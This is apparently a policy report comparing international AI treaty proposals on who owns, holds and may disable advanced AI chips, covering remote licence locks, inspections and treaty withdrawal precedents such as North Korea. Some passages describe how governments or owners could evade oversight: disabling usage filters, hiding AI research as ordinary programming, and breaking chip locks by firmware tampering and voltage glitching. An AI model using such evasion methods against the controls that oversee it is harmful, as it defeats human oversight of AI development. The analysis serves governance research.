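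The drafts would otherwise rely on watching researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, few enough to interview and keep track of, and any of them might report a secret project. If models did most of the coding and testing, a government could run such a project with fewer people and less risk of a whistleblower. It would still need some researchers as long as models were poor at choosing what to study. Scher had warned that once AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would need to know whether anyone was using a model to develop AI, which he called a much harder problem.

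To address this, inspectors could monitor how people use the models. Many AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is comprehensive. AI research would be harder to detect than weapons work because it resembles ordinary programming, and a government that ran its own models could disable the company's filters. Another option is to allow only models released before a certain date, which would remove much of the benefit of keeping the chips. If neither worked, the power-off rule could apply, since Article VII covers prohibited activities in general and gives large-scale training as only one example. Inspectors who could not rule out forbidden research would then have grounds to demand that a data centre shut down, even if it had never trained a model.

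## Which design do the other AI treaty texts and proposals adopt?

Most other AI treaty texts also leave chips with their owners, often because they have no clause on who holds them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only Scher and colleagues' November draft would consolidate chips into monitored facilities. A plan published in 2026 would go further by putting most advanced chips under an international organisation's control, but it does not specify who would own them.

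A treaty changes only the rights it mentions, so a text that doesn't mention ownership or custody leaves the chips with their current owners and holders. Safeguards are therefore the default design. But some of these texts are campaign documents about a page long, and may have been written without considering who should hold the chips.

### The Miotti–Wasil treaty

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, of the campaign group Control AI, published a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Under Article V, each state would report the amount and location of its "large concentrations of advanced hardware". The reporting procedure would have to make it possible to verify the hardware in declared facilities and to detect secret facilities.

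The Miotti–Wasil treaty follows the safeguards model in outline but doesn't provide for inspectors. States would promise only to negotiate in good faith over admitting independent evaluators, and Article VI leaves the creation of an agency to further negotiation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the IAEA, which already existed, but the Miotti–Wasil treaty could be in force for years before anyone had the right to enter a data centre. The draft also doesn't define what counts as a large concentration, so a government could report only its ten biggest sites and claim to have complied.

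Governments would keep the right to stop a training run. Each would prepare and test an emergency plan for halting a run before it crossed the limit or immediately afterwards. At a site as large as the example data centre, the plan would have to work within three hours.

The treaty does use the word "possession", but for AI systems. States would have to prohibit anyone from possessing a system above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Article II makes no exception for older ones. Miotti and Wasil (2023) described this limit as around the size of ChatGPT in *Taking control*, a policy paper published a few weeks earlier. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times as much compute to train, so people with copies would have to delete them. The MIRI drafts avoid this by letting people keep existing models. The Miotti–Wasil treaty therefore lets owners keep their chips but bans many of the models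 that run on them, and that ban would be much harder to enforce now than in 2023.

The treaty's definition of a FLOP as a 32-bit operation is also a drafting problem, because developers now train large models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. On a literal reading, a very large training run might contain few operations that count.

### Approving training without holding the chips

Another group of texts would regulate AI training more than the chips used for it. A 2023 open letter calling for an international AI treaty lists four components: limits on training compute that fall over time, a joint safety laboratory, access to safe models, and a commission to monitor compliance. None assigns any right over chips. The commission could work as an inspectorate, but the letter is equally compatible with custody or international ownership.

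*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a related draft by Tolga Bilge, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). Under TAISC, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These training limits don't by themselves require anyone to give up chips.

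The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes an agency like the IAEA that would approve new training runs above a certain size and the release of finished models. Training anything more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would be illegal unless developers could guarantee its safety. The proposal lists ways to check compliance, including tracking chips, inspecting data centres and chip factories, and monitoring energy use, but has no rule on who owns or holds the chips.

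PauseAI gives one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as an example of the size at which runs would need approval. This limit is very low. Developers often train a model on about 20 words or word fragments per parameter, which at this size takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a day and a half on a single H100 at half its rated speed. An agency that relied on inspecting large data centres would miss almost every such run, so approval would depend on developers asking for it. PauseAI's 10²⁵ FLOP limit for models beyond GPT-4 is more realistic, because reaching it within a year takes over 300 H100s.

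*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, while governments build lasting institutions and scientists work out how to control advanced AI. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes a 2025 proposal by Miotti and others, probably a later edition of this plan. They list its measures as on-site inspectors, a register of chip locations, licences for developers, approval before training, and kill-switches, but not consolidation. If the 2025 proposal is the same plan, *A Narrow Path* combines safeguards with a licensing system and a power to disable chips.

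A licensing system can control use quite tightly without changing who owns the chips. American banks, for instance, own their money-transfer systems but have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Several of these proposals include similar rules for companies that rent out chips. These companies would have to identify their customers and, in some versions, refuse to serve unlicensed developers. They would then be doing part of the inspector's work, and the arrangement would be only as reliable as the companies and their governments.

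The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose in the same paper, relies heavily on governments. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, would audit any model above a compute threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would also require cloud companies to report how much computation their customers use, and would allow routine and short-notice inspections. Scholefield and colleagues think an international institution could usefully carry out the inspections, because this would reduce suspicion between states, but they leave enforcement to the states.

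This is a safeguards design in which most inspectors are national. Scholefield and colleagues note that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, because those tests require security clearances and deep access to the model. American officials would then judge American models and ask China to accept the result. In early 2025 China had no official national safety institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The British and American institutes had already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two countries are close allies, and the arrangement would be much harder to extend to rivals.

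### Deciding who can get chips

Other proposals use the supply of new chips to make states accept inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would build on existing export controls, and states would have to accept oversight of large training runs to get the most advanced chips. An International AI Agency would monitor the rules in each country.

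Under such an agreement, suppliers have the most power before the sale. Afterwards, they can refuse to sell the buyer more chips, but they cannot take back the ones it already has. Because chips become outdated within about four years, a cut-off would gradually push a state behind its rivals, but it would do little to stop a training run that takes two months. The threat of a cut-off would also be weaker against China, which has its own chip factories and is expanding them.

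*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a way to restrict access to computing resources, the global Compute Pause Button. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan includes inspectors, limits on chip production, export controls, and chips that need a renewable licence to keep working. The licence would divide the four rights differently from an ordinary sale, because the buyer would get title and possession but someone else could still switch the chip off.

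### One international AI project

Several proposals would create an international laboratory to develop advanced AI. The best known is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil describe MAGIC as the world's only AGI project. It would work in closed facilities on an isolated network and hire researchers from all its member countries.

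Only MAGIC could train models above a moratorium threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between a lower danger threshold and that limit, it would regulate training either directly or through regulators it certified. Development below the danger threshold would be unaffected. Others could therefore keep using chips for smaller projects, and MAGIC would not need to own those chips to maintain its monopoly. Under the emergency plan, regulators would rehearse contacting outside companies to halt a training run or withdraw a model, which implies that those companies would still run data centres.

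MAGIC would need control over the chips it used itself, because renting space on a commercial network would defeat the purpose of having an isolated one. Chatham House, a British research institute, similarly says that an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, would need its own technical infrastructure, which could include data centres. *CERN for AI*, a plan for a European laboratory from the International Center for Future Generations, allocates €30–35 billion over three years for access to computing infrastructure. The full amount would buy about a million H100s at their release price, but "access" could also mean renting, in which case the laboratory might own very few.

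An international laboratory would need only a small share of the world's chips to do the largest training runs. About 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could reach TAISC's upper limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months. Even a project with 100,000 H100s would have about 0.5% of the AI chips shipped by late 2025.

Enforcing the monopoly is a much bigger job, because 32 H100s outside the laboratory could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Someone would have to inspect the other 99.5% of chips, or at least those in large clusters. A project like MAGIC therefore combines ownership or custody of a few chips with safeguards on the rest. Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, it would reserve the most dangerous research for an international body. But the Authority would also have owned the world's uranium, and MAGIC would not control the equivalent raw material.

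Defenders of a joint project have two good arguments. First, a laboratory might attract the experts that an inspectorate also needs, while a ban would give scientists little to do. Wasil and others make this argument in work that Scholefield and colleagues cite, and the 1946 board had the same worry about recruitment. Second, a joint project could reduce competition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that an international project would be more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly on AGI, which could leave more time to manage the risks. But the project would also concentrate power, and it would be less likely to include China if it were outside the UN than if the UN led it. Without China, the laboratory would have a monopoly only among its members.

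The main objection is to exempting an international laboratory from the training limit. Miotti and Wasil want the limit because nobody, including such a laboratory, knows how to control the systems beyond it. Their November 2023 treaty doesn't mention MAGIC, although its agency would do research and could lift the ban given compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Scholefield and colleagues explicitly reject an exemption for an international research institute. The exemption would be easier to defend if the laboratory studied existing large models and trained new ones only after outside experts agreed that it could control them.

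A monopoly on large training runs could also spread to smaller ones. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP after six years. A single H100 could complete a training run of that size in 16 days. Although the founders had reserved only the largest projects for the laboratory, it could then keep its monopoly only if someone controlled almost every advanced chip in the world.

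### The compute organisation proposed in 2026

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) that would take control of most advanced chips from the start. It would gather them into a very small number of approved sites, develop advanced AI there, and let states run the resulting models for approved purposes. Only facilities it supervised could do AI research above a compute threshold, and the rule would cover more research as the threshold fell.

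The IOCCR proposal argues that ordinary inspection would miss too much. It estimates that better training methods and later improvements to finished models each triple what developers can get from the same hardware every year, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. States could also use permitted models to design weapons. The IOCCR would therefore monitor all communication between its AI systems and the outside world. This addresses a weakness of the MIRI drafts, which concentrate on detecting new training. Resident inspectors could do the same monitoring in a company's data centre, but they would have to ask the operator to cut off a user, whereas the IOCCR could do it directly.

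The proposal gives the IOCCR possession of the chips and lets it decide how states use them, but has no clause on who owns them. Some of its wording suggests custody, such as the provision that states would gradually "regain control" of a larger share of the chips as conditions stabilised. The IOCCR would also model its fast decision-making on the European Coal and Steel Community, which regulated its members' coal and steel industries from 1952 without owning the mines and mills. Other wording, such as a reference to the IOCCR's own computing capacity, suggests ownership. The proposal predicts resistance from private companies, but doesn't mention buying their chips or compensating them.

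The plan for sharing out computing time would make ordinary custody difficult. The IOCCR could set quotas that better reflected each country's population and need. If quotas depended on population alone, the United States, with about 4% of the world's people and nearly three quarters of AI computing capacity, would lose the use of most of the chips on its soil. In a reversal of Euratom's arrangement, an American company that lost the use of its chips would still hold title to them, but it could not physically access them, and they would run other countries' programs. Its title would be worth little more than a claim for compensation.

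Custodians normally give owners back what they deposited, or something of equal value. An organisation that redistributed computing time would be taking property from some countries' companies for the benefit of others, so it would probably first have to buy the chips or have governments buy them. Drafters who wanted quotas without transferring ownership could instead tax the owners' computing time and give the proceeds to poorer countries.

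Location also affects who would own the chips. Half of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would need about 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of 14 large nuclear reactors, if their sites used as much power per chip as the example data centre. The IOCCR could not quickly build that much capacity in a few places, and the proposal has it start with existing sites. But the proposal also puts the facilities in remote areas, so that states could attack them as a last resort without killing many people, and some existing sites are in cities, such as Colossus 1 in Memphis. Most of the capacity would eventually have to move, and whoever paid for the new sites would have a good argument for owning them.

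The IOCCR's power over the chips would still depend on physical control. According to the proposal, restricting access does nothing if a state breaks away and keeps the hardware on its territory. In that case, the proposal relies on remote off-switches and, in extreme cases, missile strikes by member states.

### The texts compared

None of these texts is a government's negotiating position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international proposals in April 2026 as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation, and as dependent on technology that was not yet ready, such as reliable meters on chips and ways to prove what someone had trained without revealing secrets. Better technology would make the safeguards model more practical, but governments would still have to decide who owns the chips.

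In the table, "no clause" means that title or possession stays where it is by default. The rows for TAISC, *A Narrow Path*, the Pause Button and the Secure Chips Agreement are based partly or wholly on other authors' summaries, and a dash marks a point those summaries do not cover.

| Text | Date | Title | Possession | Permission to use | Right to remove or disable | Resulting design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
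| MAGIC, in *Taking control* | 2023 | Outsiders can keep their chips | MAGIC for its own facilities, outsiders for theirs | MAGIC alone above 10²⁴ FLOP; it regulates a middle band | Regulators can halt development in an emergency | International project, with safeguards on other chips |
| Open letter for an AI treaty | 2023 | No clause | No clause | Owner, within training limits | No clause | Undecided |
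| Miotti–Wasil treaty | November 2023 | No clause | No clause | Owner, within limits that states enforce | States must be able to halt a run | Safeguards, with the agency left for later |
| TAISC | By March 2025 | – | – | Joint laboratory alone above 10²³ FLOP; nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | – | International project; treatment of other chips unclear |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | September 2024 | – | – | Buyer, if its state accepts oversight | Suppliers can withhold new chips | Safeguards, enforced through supply |
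| PauseAI | October 2024 | No clause | No clause | Agency approves larger training runs and releases | No clause | Safeguards, with approval of use |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | – | – | Licensed developers, with approval before training | Kill-switches | Probably safeguards, with licensing |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | March 2025 | No clause | No clause | Owner, subject to audits | States pause development | Safeguards, mostly with national inspectors |
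| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | June 2025 | – | – | Owner, under a renewable licence | Chips stop without a licence | Safeguards, with a remote lock |
| MIRI's September draft (If Anyone Builds It) | September 2025 | Owner | Owner or a data centre it uses | Owner, with ISIA approval for mid-sized training | Owner, but ISIA can order chips off and supervises destruction | Safeguards, with strong powers |
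| MIRI's November draft (Scher and colleagues) | November 2025 | Owner | Owner or a data centre it uses | Owner, with American and Chinese approval for mid-sized training | Owner, but the CTB approves transfers and can order chips off | Safeguards, with some features of custody |
| IOCCR, in *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* | 2026 | Not specified | IOCCR | IOCCR, with quotas for states | IOCCR can cut off access; member states can trigger off-switches | Custody, or ownership if it also takes title |

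## Can a remote lock on chips replace physical custody?

An agency with a remote off-switch could stop AI chips without guarding the building they are in. Engineers have designed chips that stop unless their owner keeps supplying fresh permission, but as of spring 2026 nobody had built a version secure enough for a treaty. Even a perfect lock would do only part of a custodian's job, because it would not show anyone what the chips had been computing.

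### How a licence lock works

The permission is a licence, a small file that a regulator signs with a secret number called a private key. The chip stores a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that could be added to chips already sold by updating their firmware, the built-in code that runs them. Each licence is valid for one chip and a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The chip checks the signature, records the licence's number so that nobody can use it twice, and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. The owner can request licences by email, so the chip needs no internet connection.

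In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed building the lock into the circuits of new chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an operation the chip cannot do without. A block generates a random number, the owner sends it to the licensing authority, and the authority signs it and sends it back. The block then allows a set amount of further work. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The chip has to stop by default, because an "off" signal might never reach a chip someone had disconnected and shielded.

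Shorter licences give the authority tighter control but make the chips more vulnerable to network faults. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, so that a fault doesn't stop the chips. In the example data centre of 100,000 H100s, a week's licence would cover about an eighth of a training run like Grok 4's, so the authority could stop such a run long before it finished. But the same data centre can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Licences short enough to stop a run of that size would also shut the site down whenever the connection failed for a few hours.

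People could not review each licence. On Petrie's working assumptions of a thousand blocks per chip and two licences per block each day, the example data centre would need 200 million signatures a day. Computers would sign the licences automatically under rules set beforehand, so whoever could change those rules would hold the real power.

### Why holding the key is a form of custody

A company that puts a remote lock on the chips in its data centre keeps its title, its building and its staff, but every chip there stops working within days if the authority no longer signs licences. The company still holds the chips but needs the authority's agreement to use them, which makes the authority a kind of custodian. The Global Compute Pause Button is therefore closer to custody than it first appears, since Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the authority withhold licences from a chip that had moved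 to a prohibited country or had links to a banned user.

Under a remote lock, the old argument about when a custodian must return plutonium would become an argument about when the authority must renew a licence. Delay would hurt the owner more than it would with plutonium, because chips earn money only while they run. If the authority failed to answer renewal requests, the owner's business would close.

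A key-holder still lacks some of a custodian's powers. It cannot move the chips, watch the network cables or stop someone copying a finished model. Nor can it tell from licence requests whether a company is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Al Ramiah and colleagues would count the allowance in FLOP, but a year's allowance for a busy commercial data centre would be enough for a very large training run. The authority would need inspectors or reliable logs to decide sensibly whether to renew a licence.

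Firmware locks also depend on a second key, which the manufacturer uses to sign the firmware. Even if a treaty shared out the licensing keys, a manufacturer that kept this key could sign a new version without the lock. For Nvidia's chips, that would leave an American company, under American law, able to unlock any of them anywhere in the world. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that would accept an update only if an agreed group of states had signed it.

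### Dividing control among several key-holders

A chip can require signatures from more than one party to keep running. If *n* parties hold keys and the chip needs *k* signatures, it stops when *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. With five states holding keys, one state can stop a chip that needs all five signatures, but four must refuse to stop a chip that needs only two.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Who controls the chips |
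|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Any key-holder can keep any chip running |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | A majority decides |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Any key-holder can stop any chip |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule as a protection against abuse, because the major states would all have to agree to disable anyone's chips. This would reassure a small country that feared one hostile key-holder. However, the rule cannot restrain the key-holders, since a government that broke the treaty could license its own chips indefinitely.

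They also discuss a mutual veto, under which each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI computing capacity. They don't expect states to use it regularly. Its purpose would be to give the trailing side some leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share technology.

If only the United States and China held keys, the only options would be these two extremes. Adding the treaty body as a third keyholder and requiring two signatures would avoid both, but the treaty body and one power could then outvote the other.

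The keys also need protection from theft and loss. Under the one-signature rule, a thief who stole a single key could license every chip. If every signature were required, the loss of one key would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends backups in several countries, and different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

### Article VII.1(d) of the November draft

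The November 2025 treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows for a remote lock on chips, which the September text does not. Article VII.1(d) lists on-chip mechanisms among the methods for verifying how chips are used. These may include remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council "disable chips if compliance cannot be verified". Unlike the draft's power-off rule, remote deactivation would not require anyone in the building to obey.

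The council needs both American and Chinese consent, so it could switch off a French data centre, but not an American one against Washington's wishes. Implemented with keys, this is the one-signature rule, under which a chip stops only when both powers refuse to license it.

The draft doesn't specify how the lock would work, and a different technical choice would reverse the political result. Suppose engineers required both American and Chinese signatures on each licence, just as the draft requires inspectors from both countries to approve mid-sized training runs. Chips would then stop whenever either country failed to sign. Each could shut down the other's data centres without the agreement that the council's rules would require. The treaty itself should therefore specify how many signatures a licence needs.

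Scher and colleagues don't rely on remote deactivation at first. They write that owners could probably bypass the monitoring features of current chips, and give this as a reason for gathering chips into declared facilities. They think inspectors might be able to monitor chips remotely, without consolidating them, if secure mechanisms became available.

### What exists so far

Parts of the technology are already in commercial use. H100s check that their firmware is genuine before starting, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence. In 2024 the American research institute CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps in 18 months to four years. It also warned that commercial versions of the technology were not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who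 had the chip in hand.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance since the CNAS report, and still estimated that mechanisms able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms by their readiness. It placed hardware off-switches and remote disablement among ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Control that requires signatures from several parties was in the lowest category, "speculative", with open questions as basic as what happens when one signatory doesn't respond. Physical inspection was in the highest category, for mechanisms that are ready to use now.

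The most ambitious project is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would put a small processor beside the AI chip to check the chip's work, and seal both in an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. An early prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail. This is a step towards monitoring, but it is not a lock. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated article, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, roughly the release price of 120 H100s. It adds that the technology was not ready for deployment and that no flexHEG projects were active at the time of writing.

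Even a finished design would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers had started at the end of 2026, the new chips would have displaced the old ones between about September 2030 and late 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would meanwhile keep running with limited guarantees or none. A treaty that capped chip production, as the November draft allows, would lengthen this period because owners would replace their chips more slowly.

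Two routes would be faster than building a lock into the chip, though both would give weaker protection. A firmware lock needs no new hardware but would need the manufacturer's help. In 2024 Petrie guessed that a robust version would take six months to develop for chips with the right security features, which the H100 appears to have. Engineers could also retrofit chips by replacing a part such as the network controller, which handles traffic between servers. Scher and colleagues think this could take one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips.

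### Could the owner break the lock?

An owner has the chips in its own building and can attack them with laboratory equipment. According to Petrie and Aarne, the usual attack on firmware is to load an altered version and disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature. If the timing is right, the chip accepts the altered firmware. Petrie's embedded design makes this much harder, because the attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits on every chip without damaging the operations they control.

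*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the lock doesn't need to be unbreakable. A government laboratory could probably cut open and alter a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. A flaw that a government secretly inserted at the factory would be more dangerous, since it could unlock a whole production run. The paper proposes tamper evidence as the standard, meaning that an attack leaves marks inspectors can find later, as with a broken IAEA seal.

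Inspecting chips for marks of tampering is a good safeguard against a state that wants to cheat without getting caught. It doesn't work against a state that has expelled the inspectors, because nobody would be there to see the marks. The lock would then have to resist open attack by a government with plenty of time, or destroy the chip when someone tampered with it. Petrie lists this only as an "ambitious" goal, and designed the lock mainly against a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars. Makers of security hardware sell small devices with tamper-responsive enclosures, but Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear whether those would withstand a state. An AI chip is also harder to enclose than these devices because it gives off far more heat.

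A lock that only one side could break might be worse than no lock. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could secretly find a way to unlock its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw or unlock everyone else's, leaving its rivals with restricted chips. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, since each side would still have working chips and could respond to a breach at once.

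### A foreign off-switch at home

Governments would also worry about how others might use a working lock. A foreign power that held the keys could threaten a country's hospitals or armed forces during an unrelated dispute. The IAEA has never had a comparable power to shut down reactors remotely. Today's chip supply would give the United States most of the influence over a lock's design, and other countries might suspect a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

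They suggest publishing the design for review by all sides, or having two rival blocs each make a checking processor for every chip. The chip would run only when both processors agreed, so neither bloc could secretly unlock its own chips. They think the extra cost might be acceptable, for instance if security rose from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. But either processor could stop the chip by disagreeing, so having two manufacturers also makes sabotage easier.

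Another reply is to limit what the lock can stop. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips could always run in small clusters and always run approved programs, such as existing models that authorities had found safe. A hospital could then keep its AI services through a diplomatic crisis. This would remove much of the threat, but the chip would have to recognise an approved program reliably, which is harder than counting clock cycles.

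### Using locks and inspectors together

Most of these weaknesses are smaller if inspectors are also in the building. They can check for tampering and tell the authority how the chips have been used, and the authority can make renewal depend on their reports. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready.

The lock would be most useful for chips that inspectors couldn't find. If a count at the example data centre showed 500 chips missing, the company might say that it had lost or scrapped them. The authority could refuse to license those 500 and let the other 99,500 keep running, without waiting for a search that could take months. Aarne and Petrie think this could restore confidence when chips really had gone missing by accident. The lock would also make stolen chips nearly worthless, and a thief is less likely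 than a government to have the equipment to break it.

An agency would still need people on site for chips without a lock. Koopmanschap and Barten treat locks and other on-chip controls as ways to avoid a complete shutdown, and cutting the building's power as the last resort. Cutting the power works on chips of any age and needs no new technology, but the agency must control the building or have an operator willing to obey.

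## What happens to the chips when a state withdraws?

An operator that shuts down a data centre to comply with a treaty can switch it back on once its government has left the treaty. The treaty's exit terms determine what obligations a former member still has. If the treaty has no such terms, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, applies by default. Under Article 70, a state that withdraws no longer has to carry out the treaty, but its exit does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created by carrying it out earlier.

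The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted this rule, gave examples in its commentary of treaties with duties that outlast membership. Under a 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, liability for accidents involving ships that a state licensed while the convention was in force continues for some time after the convention ends. A state that leaves the European Convention on Human Rights still has to answer for what it did as a member.

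### Title, custody and inspection under the default rule

Suppose an international body has bought the 100,000 H100s in the example data centre, and the host state then withdraws. The sale is complete, so the body should still own the chips. But the state's promises to admit the body's staff and leave the building alone are continuing duties, which would end with the treaty unless a separate agreement preserved them. The body could then own the chips but have no right to visit them. A host-state agreement with its own exit terms would help. The *1986 VCLTIO*, a companion convention for treaties that involve international organisations, covers such agreements and has a section on what happens when they end.

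Custody is harder to sort out. The company could argue that it deposited its chips only because the treaty required it to, so the agency must return them. The remaining members could answer that the deposit is an existing legal situation, which withdrawal doesn't undo. Article 70 doesn't clearly favour either side, and the company couldn't invoke it, because the commission's commentary limits the rule to the rights of states and excludes the "vested interests" of individuals. The custody contract therefore needs to settle the matter. If it let owners reclaim their chips whenever their government withdrew, it would fail when other states most needed it. It could instead let the owner sell the chips to a buyer in a member country, or keep using them remotely at a site abroad.

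A right to inspect is the weakest of the three models after a state withdraws, because inspectors can visit only if the state lets them in. Former partners keep the records they have collected and any claims over past violations, but they lose access to the data centres. A chip treaty could follow the example of human rights treaties and require a former member to hand over its data centres' logs for the whole period of its membership. The logs would help show whether the state had cheated before it left, but not what it has done since.

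### North Korea: the inspectors left first

Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that the notice was meant to let the Council deal with an exit that might threaten international peace.

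North Korea (DPRK) first gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA had asked for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste stores. It suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out the fuel's history, and in June it gave up its IAEA membership. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that, in the agency's view, North Korea still had to accept inspections after leaving. North Korea claimed a special status that excused it from most of them. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and its plutonium laboratory in return for two modern power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

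The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and deliveries of fuel oil stopped. On 12 December North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act "unilaterally". The director general replied that this would break the safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2002). Between 22 and 24 December the North Koreans cut the seals, including those at the reactor's used-fuel pond (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). They also covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. The last inspectors left on 31 December, taking the cut seals and the tapes from 15 cameras, according to the IAEA.

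North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and said it would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already used up all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports a general view that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003. The parties to the NPT have never issued an agreed statement on this, and the IAEA could not decide it for them because it is not a party to the treaty.

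North Korea was still a member when it expelled the inspectors, whichever date is used for its withdrawal. It had broken the rules before it left, so a longer notice period would have made no difference unless someone had acted on the breach. Ford notes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea gave its 1993 notice after inspectors had caught it violating the treaty, and completed its exit after American officials had confronted it over enrichment. Drafters of a chip treaty should therefore expect that a state giving notice may already be cheating. Under the commission's commentary, a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. To close the loophole that North Korea claimed to have found, a chip treaty could add that any later notice restarts the full notice period.

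All the plutonium was in North Korea, in buildings that North Koreans ran. By late January 2003, North Korea might already have been moving the used fuel rods by truck, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003). The Security Council expressed concern in April, and imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons* later put the country's separated plutonium at 30 to 50 kilograms, enough for at least half a dozen weapons. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal, but left again in April 2009 when North Korea ended all cooperation.

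In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park defend the regime because inspections exposed North Korea's violations and gave other governments a legitimate basis for responding, even though inspections could not prevent the country from withdrawing or building a bomb. This is a reasonable defence of inspection, but other governments had more than three years between the expulsion of the inspectors and the first nuclear test, and they still failed to prevent the test. If a state withdrew from an agreement on chips, other governments might have only days to act.

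### Britain: title changed hands and nothing moved

Britain's exit from Euratom was far more orderly. Until then, Euratom had legal title to the plutonium and enriched uranium in Britain's civil plants. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, but Euratom's rules still applied there until the end of that year. Britain then had about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium on its soil, nearly all of it at Sellafield in north-west England.

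Article 83 of the Withdrawal Agreement between Britain and the European Union ended Euratom's ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium in Britain at the end of 2020. The material became the property of whoever had the right to use it, which in most cases was a British body. Where that right belonged to a government or company in the EU, Euratom kept some powers over the material, including a say in its sale and the right to have it deposited in supervised stores. Under Article 84, Britain also took over and paid for Euratom's inspection equipment in the country.

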